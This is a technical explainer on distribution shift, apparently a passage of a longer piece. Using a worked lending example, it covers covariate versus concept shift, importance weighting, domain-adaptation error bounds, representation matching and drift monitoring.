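The guarantee assumes a single distribution from the first step, because err(h) is the mean of the error variable *under the distribution that produced the loans*. When the target distribution differs, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but for the mean error in the source rather than in the target. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, conclude less exactly that the inequality does not hold across domains, and that the guarantee fails with it. Predicting default for late payers has an error rate of 28% in the source, but 32.8%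 after the share of applicants from shrinking industries falls from 50% to 10%. The difference is nearly ten times the half-point margin, and more source data would not reduce it. Ten million past loans would shrink the margin to a twentieth of a point, but the error rate in the target would still be 32.8%.

The proof also requires the loans to be independent. If many borrowers default together in a recession, the loans are not independent, and 100,000 of them give a less precise estimate than the formula implies.

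### Infinite classes of rules

A linear credit score has real-valued coefficients, so there are infinitely many possible scores and the formula above is useless. The usual replacement for the number of rules is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines can divide three points in a plane (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class with VC dimension k can produce at most (en/k)ᵏ different labellings of n points once n exceeds k, which for large n is far fewer than the 2ⁿ conceivable ones. Zhao's version of the guarantee is then

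err(h) ≤ êrr(h) + √[C(k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

for every rule h in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant.

The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size and swaps their members at random. The swaps make no difference on average only if both samples come from the same distribution. Theorists call such guarantees "distribution-free" because they hold for any distribution, but the training and test data must still share that distribution.

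For large neural networks, which often have many more parameters than training examples, VC bounds are usually too loose to be useful even without a shift. Zhao surveys sharper bounds, some based on how confidently a network separates the classes and others on how far training moves it from a prior distribution over predictors. These also bound the error under the distribution that generated the sample. Bounding the error under a different target distribution requires further terms. For example, *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) adds two terms to a VC bound, one for the change in P(X) and one for the change in P(Y|X).

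### Deriving the weights

Under covariate shift one can do better than bound the damage, because the source data are enough to estimate the target risk itself. Write P_S and P_T for the source and target distributions. The target risk is a sum over all combinations of input and outcome, and multiplying and dividing each term by P_S(x,y) gives

R_T(f) = Σ P_T(x,y) loss(y, f(x)) = Σ P_S(x,y) · [P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y)] · loss(y, f(x)).

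This is an average over the source in which each example counts in proportion to the ratio in square brackets. The ratio splits into two factors:

P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y) = [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · [P_T(y|x) / P_S(y|x)].

Covariate shift means that the second factor is 1. If w(x) stands for the first factor, then

R_T(f) = E_S[w(X) loss(Y, f(X))].

This reweighting, called importance weighting, divides by P_S(x), so it requires support overlap. If an input occurs only in the target, the source has no example of it to weight, and the weighted average omits that input's contribution to the target risk.

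The formula needs outcomes from the source but only inputs from the target, and the lender has those inputs as soon as people apply. The earlier advertisement raised the share of irregular incomes from 20% to 50% but did not change the default rates within each income group. Irregular earners therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and steady earners get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

With many input variables, we can't find the weights by counting cases. We can estimate the target and source densities separately and divide the first by the second, but small errors in the source density become large errors in the weights. Kernel mean matching avoids the division by directly computing non-negative weights, averaging about 1, that make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs as closely as possible.

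### The cost of large weights

A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary one over the same number of examples. If losses vary about equally at every input, n weighted examples give roughly the same precision as n / E_S[w(X)²] examples drawn from the target. After the advertisement, the lender's 100,000 past loans give about as much precision as 64,000 loans drawn from the target.

The loss of precision can be much worse. Suppose irregular earners had been only one in a thousand of the source applicants but were still half of the target. Each would get a weight of 500, and the roughly 100 in the lender's file would carry half of the total weight. The whole file would then give about as much precision as 400 loans drawn from the target.

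With continuous inputs, the weights may be unbounded. Kouw and Loog take two normal distributions with the same mean, where the source has variance 1. If the target's variance is larger, its tails are fatter, so the few source examples in the tails get very large weights. Once the target variance reaches 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, even though the supports overlap completely. A model trained with such weights may be fitted to one heavily weighted example, with almost no influence from the rest. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove guarantees for unbounded weights in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, but only if the weights' mean square is finite.

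Some methods give up part of the correction for stability. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise the estimated weights to several powers, from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting), fit a model with each, and average the models in proportions chosen from the data. A power of 1/2, for example, turns a weight of 500 into about 22. Another method computes the weights from a summary of the inputs, so that changes in irrelevant details do not produce large weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives conditions under which this lowers expected target risk in large samples, provided that the summary is sufficient, meaning roughly that it keeps everything the inputs reveal about the outcome.

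Sometimes the source data include too few examples where target inputs fall, and no method can make up for this. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how thinly the source covers the neighbourhoods of target inputs. In one of their examples, the target inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but the source density drops to zero at the midpoint, in proportion to |x|^γ. The larger γ is, the fewer source examples lie near the midpoint and the less the source labels help. Their lower bounds on the error apply even to a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so better estimates of the weights would not overcome them. The measure also depends on which population is the source. Labels from a narrow group may be nearly useless for the broad population that contains it, even though labels from the broad population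 can help with the narrow group.

### When weighting is unnecessary

In the advertisement example, a model with a separate forecast for each income group will approach the right default rates with or without weights. But if the lender had to quote a single default rate for everybody, unweighted training would give 8% and weighted training would give 12.5%, which is the right figure for the target.

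A model is well specified if it can express the true P(Y|X). For such a model weighting removes no bias, because there is none to remove, and it usually adds variance. Shimodaira's 2000 paper already showed that the unweighted version is the most efficient of the family when the model is well specified and the sample is very large. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to finite samples and to every possible method. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the loss −log p(y|x). They prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, its target loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

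Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

and that in the worst case no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Here I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. I_S measures how precisely the source data determine the model's parameters, and I_T how much the target loss rises if the parameters are slightly off. The weights need not be bounded, since the method does not use them.

If a linear regression has one input and no intercept, and the input's mean moves from 0 to 3 while its variance stays at 1, the trace is 3² + 1 = 10. Without the shift it would be 1, so the lender would need ten times as much source data for the same accuracy. For weighted maximum likelihood, the corresponding quantity in Ge and colleagues' analysis is about 30,000.

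Ge and colleagues show, however, that if the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can settle on the wrong parameters no matter how much data it has, in cases where the weighted version finds the right ones. They also prove that weighting is the optimal method under misspecification, but only for specially constructed examples.

Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are flexible enough to count as approximately well specified. That is a fair reason not to weight a large network by default, but their theorem does not really cover large networks, because it requires the sample size to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of parameters d. For logistic regression, the threshold they derive grows at least as fast as d⁴, though they admit it may be higher than necessary. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the result as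 one for low-dimensional, well-specified models. Ge and colleagues also cite work by Cong Ma and others proving that unweighted fitting is suboptimal for a flexible, nonparametric class of functions.

### Weighting when the relationship has changed

If the lender that does not record industry treats the fall in late payers from 60% to 44% as covariate shift, reweighting gives late payers a weight of 0.44/0.60 = 0.73 and everyone else a weight of 0.56/0.40 = 1.4. These mild weights reduce the effective sample size only from 100,000 loans to about 90,000, so variance is not a concern.

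| Rule | Accuracy in the source | Reweighted forecast for the target | Actual accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict default if late | 72.0% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| Predict default for nobody | 48.0% | 55.2% | 75.2% |
| Predict default for everybody | 52.0% | 44.8% | 24.8% |
| Predict default unless late | 28.0% | 27.2% | 32.8% |

The reweighted estimate of the current rule's accuracy is slightly higher than before, because late payers, who are harder to predict, have become rarer. But the rule's actual accuracy falls by almost five points, so the lender would have made a better forecast without reweighting. The lender would also keep its current rule, although the best rule based on X is now to predict that nobody will default.

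Reweighting fails here because the weights depend only on x. Of 1,000 source applicants, 600 have made a late payment, and 420 of those default while 180 repay. Reweighting multiplies both numbers by 0.73, giving 308 and 132, so the default rate stays at 70%. Among 1,000 target applicants, 180 late payers default and 260 repay. To reproduce these numbers, the lender would have to weight late payers who defaulted by 0.43 and late payers who repaid by 1.44. These weights include the second factor of the ratio, P_T(y|x)/P_S(y|x), which the derivation set to 1. Estimating that factor requires inputs and outcomes observed together in the target, and Kouw and Loog conclude that adaptation to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data.

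A less flexible model has the same problem. Reweighting can make it more accurate at some inputs and less accurate at others, but the model still fits the source relationship. In Dharmakeerthi and colleagues' linear model, for example, reweighting does not correct the confounded source slope.

The training data also don't show whether reweighting will help. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes tasks that look identical from the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs, although reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in another.

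### The case for assuming covariate shift

Theorists assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed partly because this makes the problem solvable. If P(Y|X) could change in any way, source labels would put no limit on the target risk. If it stays fixed, the target differs from the source only in its mix of inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data that are often easy to get. Even so, Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, though most of these examples can be unlabelled.

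The assumption is also plausible for some tasks. If X contains everything that determines the outcome, apart from noise that behaves the same way everywhere, then P(Y|X) can change only if the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. Kpotufe and Martinet defend the assumption for classifying images, speech and documents. A photograph of a dog normally contains whatever a person would use to label it, so knowing where the photograph came from should add little information.

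*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out that the same idea was already implicit in classical statistical work on missing data, where the complete records stand in for the whole population. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey on whether a city is overpopulated, conducted in its main square. People who live in the centre are overrepresented, so respondents are weighted according to how far from it they live. This works if people who live equally far out hold the same views on average whether or not they visit the square. It fails if people who dislike crowds stay away, because a dislike of crowds then affects both who is asked and what they answer.

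Weighting does work for the earlier lender that records industry, because it faces only covariate shift. The lender would give people from shrinking industries a weight of 0.2 and everyone else 1.8, whether or not they had paid late. These weights give the correct forecast of 67.2% for the old rule of predicting default for late payers. They are more uneven than before, so the 100,000 loans would give only about as much precision as 61,000 unweighted ones, but the lender would be estimating the right quantity.

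In medicine, the covariate shift assumption often needs more defence than it gets. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) motivates it with the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically while the relationship between symptoms and disease stays the same. The assumption is safe only if the recorded demographics and symptoms account for any difference in how common the disease is. Otherwise, patients with the same symptoms have different chances of disease at different hospitals, as with the medical test earlier.

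## Why deployment inputs without labels cannot give a guarantee

The lender that does not record industry sees the share of late payers fall from 60% to 44%, and it does not yet know which new applicants will repay. At least two explanations fit. In world A, a new advertisement has attracted more careful payers, and the default rates are still 70% for late payers and 25% for everyone else. In world B, shrinking industries have lost most of their workers, and the rates have dropped to 41% and 12%. The past loans and the mix of new applicants are the same in both worlds.

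Any method the lender uses to turn its data into a rule gets the same kind of data in both worlds. It therefore produces the same rule in both or, if chance plays a part, produces each rule with the same probability in both worlds. Predicting repayment for people without a late payment is right in either world, so only the predictions for late payers are in question.

| Rule | Error in world A | Error in world B |
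|---|---|---|
| Predict default if late | 27.2% | 32.8% |
| Predict default for nobody | 44.8% | 24.8% |

If the lender keeps its old rule, it loses 8 points against the best rule in world B. If it switches to predicting default for nobody, it loses 17.6 points in world A. If it instead predicts default for each late payer with probability q, it loses 17.6(1 − q) points in A and 8q points in B. The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, at q ≈ 0.69, where the lender loses 5.5 points in either world. No method can guarantee a smaller loss in both. More past loans or more applications would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the lender knows the source distribution and the new mix of inputs exactly.

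Forecasting probabilities reduces the problem but does not remove it. Forecasts halfway between the two worlds' probabilities, 55% for late payers and 19% for the rest, have an expected squared error 0.012 above the minimum in either world. The old forecasts would achieve the minimum in A but exceed it by 0.047 in B.

The losses are this small only because there are just two worlds. If P(Y|X) could change in any way, every fixed rule would get every prediction wrong in some world, and no method could guarantee an error below the 50% of a coin toss. A guarantee therefore needs a restriction on how P(Y|X) can change. For example, if the lender knew the late-payment and default rates within each industry group, and knew that only the mix of industries had changed, it could work out from the 44% that it was in world B. The lender could also use outcomes, since the repayment records of 50 new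 late payers would identify the right world about 98% of the time.

### The joint-error bound

Theorists usually express guarantees under distribution shift as upper limits on the target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the limit on which much later work builds. For every rule h in a class H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling error.

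The first term, err_S(h), is the rule's error in the source, which the lender can estimate from its past loans. The second term, ½d, measures how much the mix of inputs differs between source and target. Two rules in H may disagree about a larger share of applicants in one than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. "Predict default if late" and "predict default for nobody" disagree about late payers, who make up 60% of source applicants and 44% of target applicants. No other pair has a larger gap, so ½d is 16 points.

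The lender can estimate d without outcomes by training a classifier to predict whether an applicant comes from the source or the target. The more accurate the best such classifier is, the larger the divergence. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which linear classifiers cannot separate the two samples but nonlinear ones separate them fairly well, so the same data have a small divergence for one class and a large one for the other. A richer class also needs more data. For the lender's four rules and 100,000 applicants from each population, the allowance for sampling error in the survey's version of the bound is about 9 points, and it shrinks towards zero as the samples grow.

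The third term, λ, does not shrink with more data. It is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H can achieve. λ enters the proof through h*, the rule that achieves this sum.

- In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
- They disagree about at most ½d more of the target applicants than of the source applicants.
- In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

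Adding these up gives err_S(h) + ½d, plus the error of h* in both populations, which is λ.

For the lender, h* is "predict default if late" in both worlds. In world A, λ is 28.0 + 27.2 = 55.2 points, and the bound on that rule's target error is 99.2%. In world B, λ is 60.8 points and the bound is 104.8%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound rules out almost nothing in world A and nothing at all in world B.

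λ is large in world A even though P(Y|X) has not changed. Late payment is a poor guide to default, and λ counts the unavoidable errors in both populations. It can also be large because the class contains no good rule. Concept shift is mixed in with these other causes, and moving from world A to world B adds only 5.6 points. The lender cannot even observe this small difference, because λ includes a target error, and estimating that takes target labels. Redko and colleagues mark a term of this kind as impossible to estimate in most of the bounds they survey.

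Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved a variant of the bound in 2009 that avoids counting the noise twice. If h is the best rule in the source, its target error is at most ½d, plus the error of the best target rule, plus the share of source applicants about whom the best source rule and the best target rule disagree. The lender's bound in world A falls to 43.2%. But in world B the two best rules disagree about every late payer, 60% of the source, and the bound is 100.8%. The improvement depends on the best rule staying the same, and the lender does not know whether it does.

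### Concept shift as a separate term

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with a direct measure of how far P(Y|X) has moved. Write f_S(x) and f_T(x) for the probability that Y = 1 given x in the source and the target. Their bound is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d̃ + min{ E_S|f_S(X) − f_T(X)|, E_T|f_S(X) − f_T(X)| },

where d̃ is a divergence between the inputs much like ½d, and again 16 points for the lender. The last term is the average change in the default rate, taken over source applicants or target applicants, whichever gives the smaller number.

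In world A this term is zero and the bound is 44%. In world B the default rate has changed by 29 points for late payers and 13 for everyone else. The change averages 22.6 points over the source mix and 20.0 over the target mix, so the bound is 64%. Both bounds are well above the true errors of 27.2% and 32.8%, but they are informative, and they differ only because of concept shift. The lender still can't tell which bound applies, because f_T is unknown without target labels.

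The separate term is older than this paper. Redko and colleagues reproduce a 2007 theorem that has the same last term but uses the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) in place of d̃. For general distributions, nobody can estimate that distance from finite samples, so later work moved to divergences tied to a class of rules.

Zhao and colleagues state their theorem for any class H, but it does not hold for every class. Suppose the class contains only "predict default for everybody" and "predict default for nobody". Both rules ignore the input, so d̃ is zero however much P(X) changes. The earlier advertisement attracted more irregular earners but did not change the default rate within any income group, so the concept-shift term is zero too. The theorem would then imply that the error of predicting default for nobody cannot rise, but it rises from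 8% to 12.5%. The class has to be rich enough to express the true P(Y|X), or at least rich enough for d̃ to reflect the changes in P(X) that are relevant to P(Y|X).

### Matching the inputs can raise the error

A developer who can't change λ can try to reduce the other two terms in the bounds by finding a representation of the inputs that looks the same in both populations and still predicts the source labels well. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this by training two parts against each other. One learns features, and the other uses them to predict whether a case came from the source or the target. The first is trained to make the second fail.

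Zhao and colleagues give a worst-case example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either population. A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both populations evenly between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But label 1 is still in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one population and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and a rule that fits the source perfectly gets every target case wrong.

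The joint-error bound still holds in this example, because the representation raises λ from 0 to 100%. But a developer without target labels can check only the source error and the divergence, and both are zero.

The representation maps the original inputs −0.25 and 1.75, which have different labels, to the same value, 0.75. This discards the information that told them apart, just as the lender does by not recording industry. One rule fitted both populations before the mapping, but afterwards P(Y|X) differs between them at every point. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), from about the same time, also constructs a small example in which the training objective is at its minimum while the target error is arbitrarily bad.

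A more general problem arises when the outcome becomes more or less common. If a representation has the same distribution in both populations, any rule based on it predicts default equally often in both. But in world B, defaults make up 52% of the source and 24.8% of the target. A rule that predicts default for 52% of applicants is wrong about at least 27.2% of the target, and one that predicts default less often makes errors in the source, so the two error rates must add up to at least 27.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. With a perfectly matched representation, the sum of the errors is at least half the square of this distance between the two distributions of Y. Here that gives a much weaker limit of about 2.9 points.

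They conclude that reducing the source error under a matched representation "will only increase the target error". This goes further than the theorem, which gives a lower bound on the sum of the two errors. As the source error falls, the lowest possible target error rises, but the actual target error may be well above that minimum and can still fall.

They trained a DANN to recognise digits across pairs of image collections drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. In all four tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, though the experiments do not separate the effect of differing digit frequencies from other effects of long training. A developer without target labels cannot see when target accuracy peaks.

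### Failures when covariate shift holds

Ben David and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled target inputs may not be enough even if P(Y|X) hasn't changed. They consider three assumptions, which are covariate shift, a small divergence between the source and target inputs, and a small λ. The joint-error bound implies that a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, without assuming covariate shift. But covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough. In either case, for any method and any sample sizes, there is a task that satisfies the assumptions and on which the method has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more.

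To construct a case with a small divergence, suppose a lender's only input is income in whole dollars, and its rules predict default below some cut-off. The source contains 1,000 different incomes, all odd numbers, and everyone in it repaid. The target contains the 1,000 even numbers in between. Any two cut-off rules disagree about a range of incomes, and the shares of the source and target that fall in any range differ by at most one in a thousand, so the divergence is tiny. Everybody in the target might repay, or everybody might default. The lender receives identical data in both cases, and whatever rule it chooses, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. Yet covariate shift holds in both, because the source and target share no income at which P(Y|X) could differ.

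Another example shows that a small λ is not enough either. In it, the whole target lies in a short range at the top of the scale, and the alternating numbers are used only there. Few source cases fall in this range, so one rule can do well in both populations whichever way the target labels turn out, but the lender can't tell which rule it is without seeing those labels.

One objection is that these examples lack support overlap. Ben David and colleagues reply that one can add every missing input to the source with a very small probability, and the phenomenon remains. That is right for any realistic sample. But once the even incomes have some probability in the source, a large enough sample will include them with their labels, and the lender can then learn what it needs, which was impossible without overlap.

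Ben-David and Urner found that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when some rule in a small known class predicts the target perfectly. For example, suppose a lender uses twenty yes-or-no inputs, which distinguish about a million kinds of applicant. If all kinds were equally common, 100,000 past loans would cover only 9% of them, and the covariate-shift assumption would not link new applicants of the other 91% to any past outcome. In settings where most of the examples can be unlabelled, the number of source labels needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, as it does without a shift.

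Assuming that similar applicants have similar default rates rules out implausible cases, such as applicants with odd incomes repaying and those with even incomes defaulting. The lender has a different problem. With only two possible inputs and 100,000 loans, it has seen each input tens of thousands of times. If it knew that covariate shift held, it would know that it was in world A and which rule to use. But it doesn't know whether covariate shift holds, and it can't find out by collecting a larger sample or assuming smoothness.

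Ben David and colleagues show that importance weighting can either help or harm, using two tasks that are closer to the lender's two worlds. In both tasks, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. (These figures are one instance of a general construction.) The available rules predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. If their labels are still 1, the source rule gets every one of them wrong, and importance weighting corrects this by moving the cut-off to 1. If concept shift has changed their labels to 0, the source rule gets every one right, but importance weighting still moves the cut-off to 1, which makes every prediction wrong.

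### Defining concept shift without overlap

The concept-shift term of Zhao and colleagues is also partly arbitrary when the source and target share few inputs, because the source distribution does not determine P(Y|X) outside its support. In their example, the source lies between −1 and 0, the target lies between 1 and 2, and they put the term at one half. One could equally well set f_S equal to f_T between 1 and 2, which makes the term zero, or set it to the opposite of f_T, which makes the target average 1. Chen and Xia trace the looseness of existing bounds to this arbitrariness and propose a definition that compares only values the two distributions determine.

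The definitions of both shifts use optimal transport, which treats the source inputs like a pile of sand to be rearranged into the shape of the target inputs. A transport plan specifies how much to move from each source input to each target input. The best plan minimises the average distance moved plus a small penalty, with weight β, on plans that pair inputs too selectively. The penalty guarantees that there is only one best plan. The covariate shift S_X is the minimum value of this sum. For each pair of inputs in the best plan, the concept shift S_Y|X compares the distribution of outcomes at the source input, in the source, with the distribution of outcomes at the target input, in the target. S_Y|X is the average of these differences. Since every pair joins an input that occurs in the source to one that occurs in the target, all these quantities are defined whether or not the supports overlap.

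For the lender, suppose the distance between "late" and "not late" is 1, and we ignore the penalty. The plan with the smallest total distance leaves 84% of applicants where they are and moves 16% from "late" to "not late", so S_X is 0.16. S_Y|X, the average difference in default rates over the pairs, is 0.272 in world B. In world A it is 0.072, although the default rates haven't changed, because the plan pairs some late payers in the source (70% default rate) with people in the target who have never paid late (25%). S_Y|X can therefore be positive under pure covariate shift, though it agrees with the usual measure when P(X) stays the same and the penalty is zero.

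The bound that Chen and Xia derive is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + L_h L′ S_X + L S_Y|X.

L_h limits how fast the prediction can change with the input, L limits how fast the loss can change with the outcome, and L′ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The bound covers regression, multi-class problems and yes-or-no outcomes, and it allows for noisy labels. For the lender's old rule, all three constants are 1, which gives the last row of this table.

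| Target error of "predict default if late" | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 27.2% | 32.8% |
| Bound of Ben-David and colleagues | 99.2% | 104.8% |
| Bound of Zhao and colleagues | 44.0% | 64.0% |
| Bound of Chen and Xia | 51.2% | 71.2% |

When the supports overlap, as they do here, the transport bound can be looser than the bound it is meant to improve on. In the simulations, which used ten inputs and logistic models for both populations, the transport bound became the tighter of the two as the shifts grew.

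### Estimating the transport measure

Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, estimates both shifts from samples. The obvious way to estimate S_X is to compute the transport cost between the two samples, but this estimate is far too high when there are many inputs, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The excess falls only as N^(−1/d) for N cases and d inputs, so with 20 inputs, halving it takes about a million times as much data. DataShifts therefore splits each sample in half. It averages the squared transport costs between source and target halves, subtracts the average squared cost between halves of the same sample, and takes the square root.

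To estimate S_Y|X, the algorithm finds the best plan for pairing the samples and averages the difference between the outcomes in each pair. This requires labels from both populations. The estimate is also biased upward when outcomes are noisy, because the algorithm compares single outcomes rather than distributions. Chen and Xia prove an upper limit on the bias that depends on the irreducible error, and argue that it will be small when the inputs predict the outcome well.

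Lending is far from meeting that condition. Even if the target were identical to the source, two randomly paired late payers would have different outcomes 42% of the time, and two people without a late payment 37.5% of the time. With large samples and a small penalty, the estimate would be about 0.40 when the true shift is zero. It would be about 0.43 in world A, where the true value is 0.07, and about 0.46 in world B, where the true value is 0.27. The lender could easily mistake noise for concept shift, or overlook a large concept shift because the estimate had barely moved.

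Chen and Xia tested the method on three tasks. The first, from a Kaggle competition, was to predict the temperature at which a mutated enzyme loses its structure. They used 9,000 such enzymes from 180 families. They trained a three-layer network on 60 families and estimated a bound for each of the other 120, using 20 input features. Most of the bounds were just above the actual errors. The concept-shift term was large, and they think this is why thousands of competitors did so poorly. They may well be right, but their measure can also count covariate shift and noise as concept shift. They also chose the 60 families with the smallest error before training as the source, so the target families were probably harder from the start.

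The second task, ColoredMNIST, has 70,000 images of digits whose colours change between environments, and the third, PACS, has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles. In both, they measured the shifts in the networks' internal representations, which had 128 and 2,048 dimensions, and compared ERM with two methods that match representations, CORAL and MMD. They computed the bound every 100 steps of training for ColoredMNIST and every 20 for PACS. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely, and the two matching methods had smaller bounds and lower errors than ERM, so matching representations does not always do harm. On PACS, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the test error.

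DataShifts needs target labels, so it cannot give a guarantee from unlabelled inputs either. A lender that has target labels can estimate its error more simply by counting mistakes. With 1,000 new loans whose outcomes are known, it could measure the error of its old rule to within about 3 points at 95% confidence, whereas the transport bound in world B is 38 points too high. But the lender cannot tell from the count how much of the error comes from the new mix of applicants and how much from changed default rates.

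## Detecting a shift and attributing lost accuracy to each part

A lender learns whether a new loan will default only months after granting it. Fraud and lost customers also take time to confirm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers therefore monitor the inputs, although changes in the inputs correlate only weakly with lost performance. Input monitoring can reveal a change in P(X), but detecting a concept shift requires outcomes or an assumption in their place.

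### Tests on inputs and outputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and computes how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With many inputs, one can test each separately, or train a classifier on half of the cases to tell source from target and check whether it does better than chance on the other half.

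The lender would easily detect the fall in the share of late payers from 60% to 44%, which is more than three standard errors even with 100 new applicants. But it would detect the same fall whether the default rates had stayed the same or dropped to 41% and 12%.

Credit scorers often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts an input into bins and adds up

(q − p) ln(q/p),

where p and q are a bin's shares of the source and the target. A common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. The decline of the shrinking industries gives a PSI of only 0.10, so the lender would hear nothing, although its best rule has changed. The earlier advertisement gives 0.42, although it caused only covariate shift.

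If the hidden industry affects only default, no test on the inputs can detect the shift, however large the sample. Testing the model's outputs does not help either, because the model computes them from the inputs. In that version of the example, the accuracy of predicting default for late payers still falls from 60.0% to 55.2%, while predicting repayment for everybody would now be right 72% of the time.

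Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated many kinds of change in two collections of small images and compared ways of condensing the images before testing for a shift. Testing the outputs of a classifier trained on the source data worked best. But output tests miss some changes in the inputs because their effects cancel out in the outputs. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the example of a model that adds two inputs. If the inputs swap ranges, the model's predictions keep the same distribution.

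Mougan and colleagues instead monitor how much each input contributes to each prediction. In one simulation, the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input separately detected no change in 50,000 cases, but the contributions had clearly changed. However, the contributions depend only on the model and its inputs, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) confirms that they stay the same under a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

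Monitors also raise alarms when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from an unchanging census dataset with 14 inputs. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Sampling noise alone gives a ten-bin PSI an average of about 9/n for a batch of n people. For 50 people that average is 0.18, so at least one of the 14 inputs will nearly always exceed the alarm threshold of 0.2. Singh also concludes that stricter significance thresholds sharply reduce false alarms in other tests, but the tabulated counts are identical with and without them.

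### Monitoring outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can track the error rate itself. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) lists several detectors that do this, including the Drift Detection Method, which signals drift when the running error rate rises about three standard deviations above its lowest level so far. Error-based detectors avoid alarms for changes that do no damage, whereas a test on inputs alone can trigger needless retraining. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) gives this as the reason error-based detectors have become more popular.

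Tracking default rates separately for each kind of applicant detects the lender's shift faster than tracking the overall error rate. The error rate rises from 28.0% to 32.8%, an increase that would reach three standard errors after the outcomes of nearly 800 new loans. The default rate among late payers falls by 29 points, which would reach three standard errors after about 23 late payers, or about 50 loans. The separate default rates also show that P(Y|X) has changed, whereas a higher error rate could also come from a new mix of applicants.

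Both calculations assume that the lender observes everyone's outcome. If it rejects late payers, it sees only whether the other applicants repay. Their default rate falls from 25% to 12%, so the model's measured accuracy rises from 75% to 88%. The lender would have to approve some late payers to discover that they have become safer.

Choosing which cases to label can mislead in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new cases that a classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and treating the shift as harmful if the model does badly on them. For the lender, these are the applicants without a late payment. The old rule classifies 88% of them correctly, so the shift would look harmless, even though the rule classifies only 41% of late payers correctly.

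### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), a method from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), uses this confidence to estimate target accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of held-out source cases. ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of those held-out cases exceed. If only 65% of the unlabelled target cases exceed the same level, the estimated target accuracy is 65%. On image and language benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

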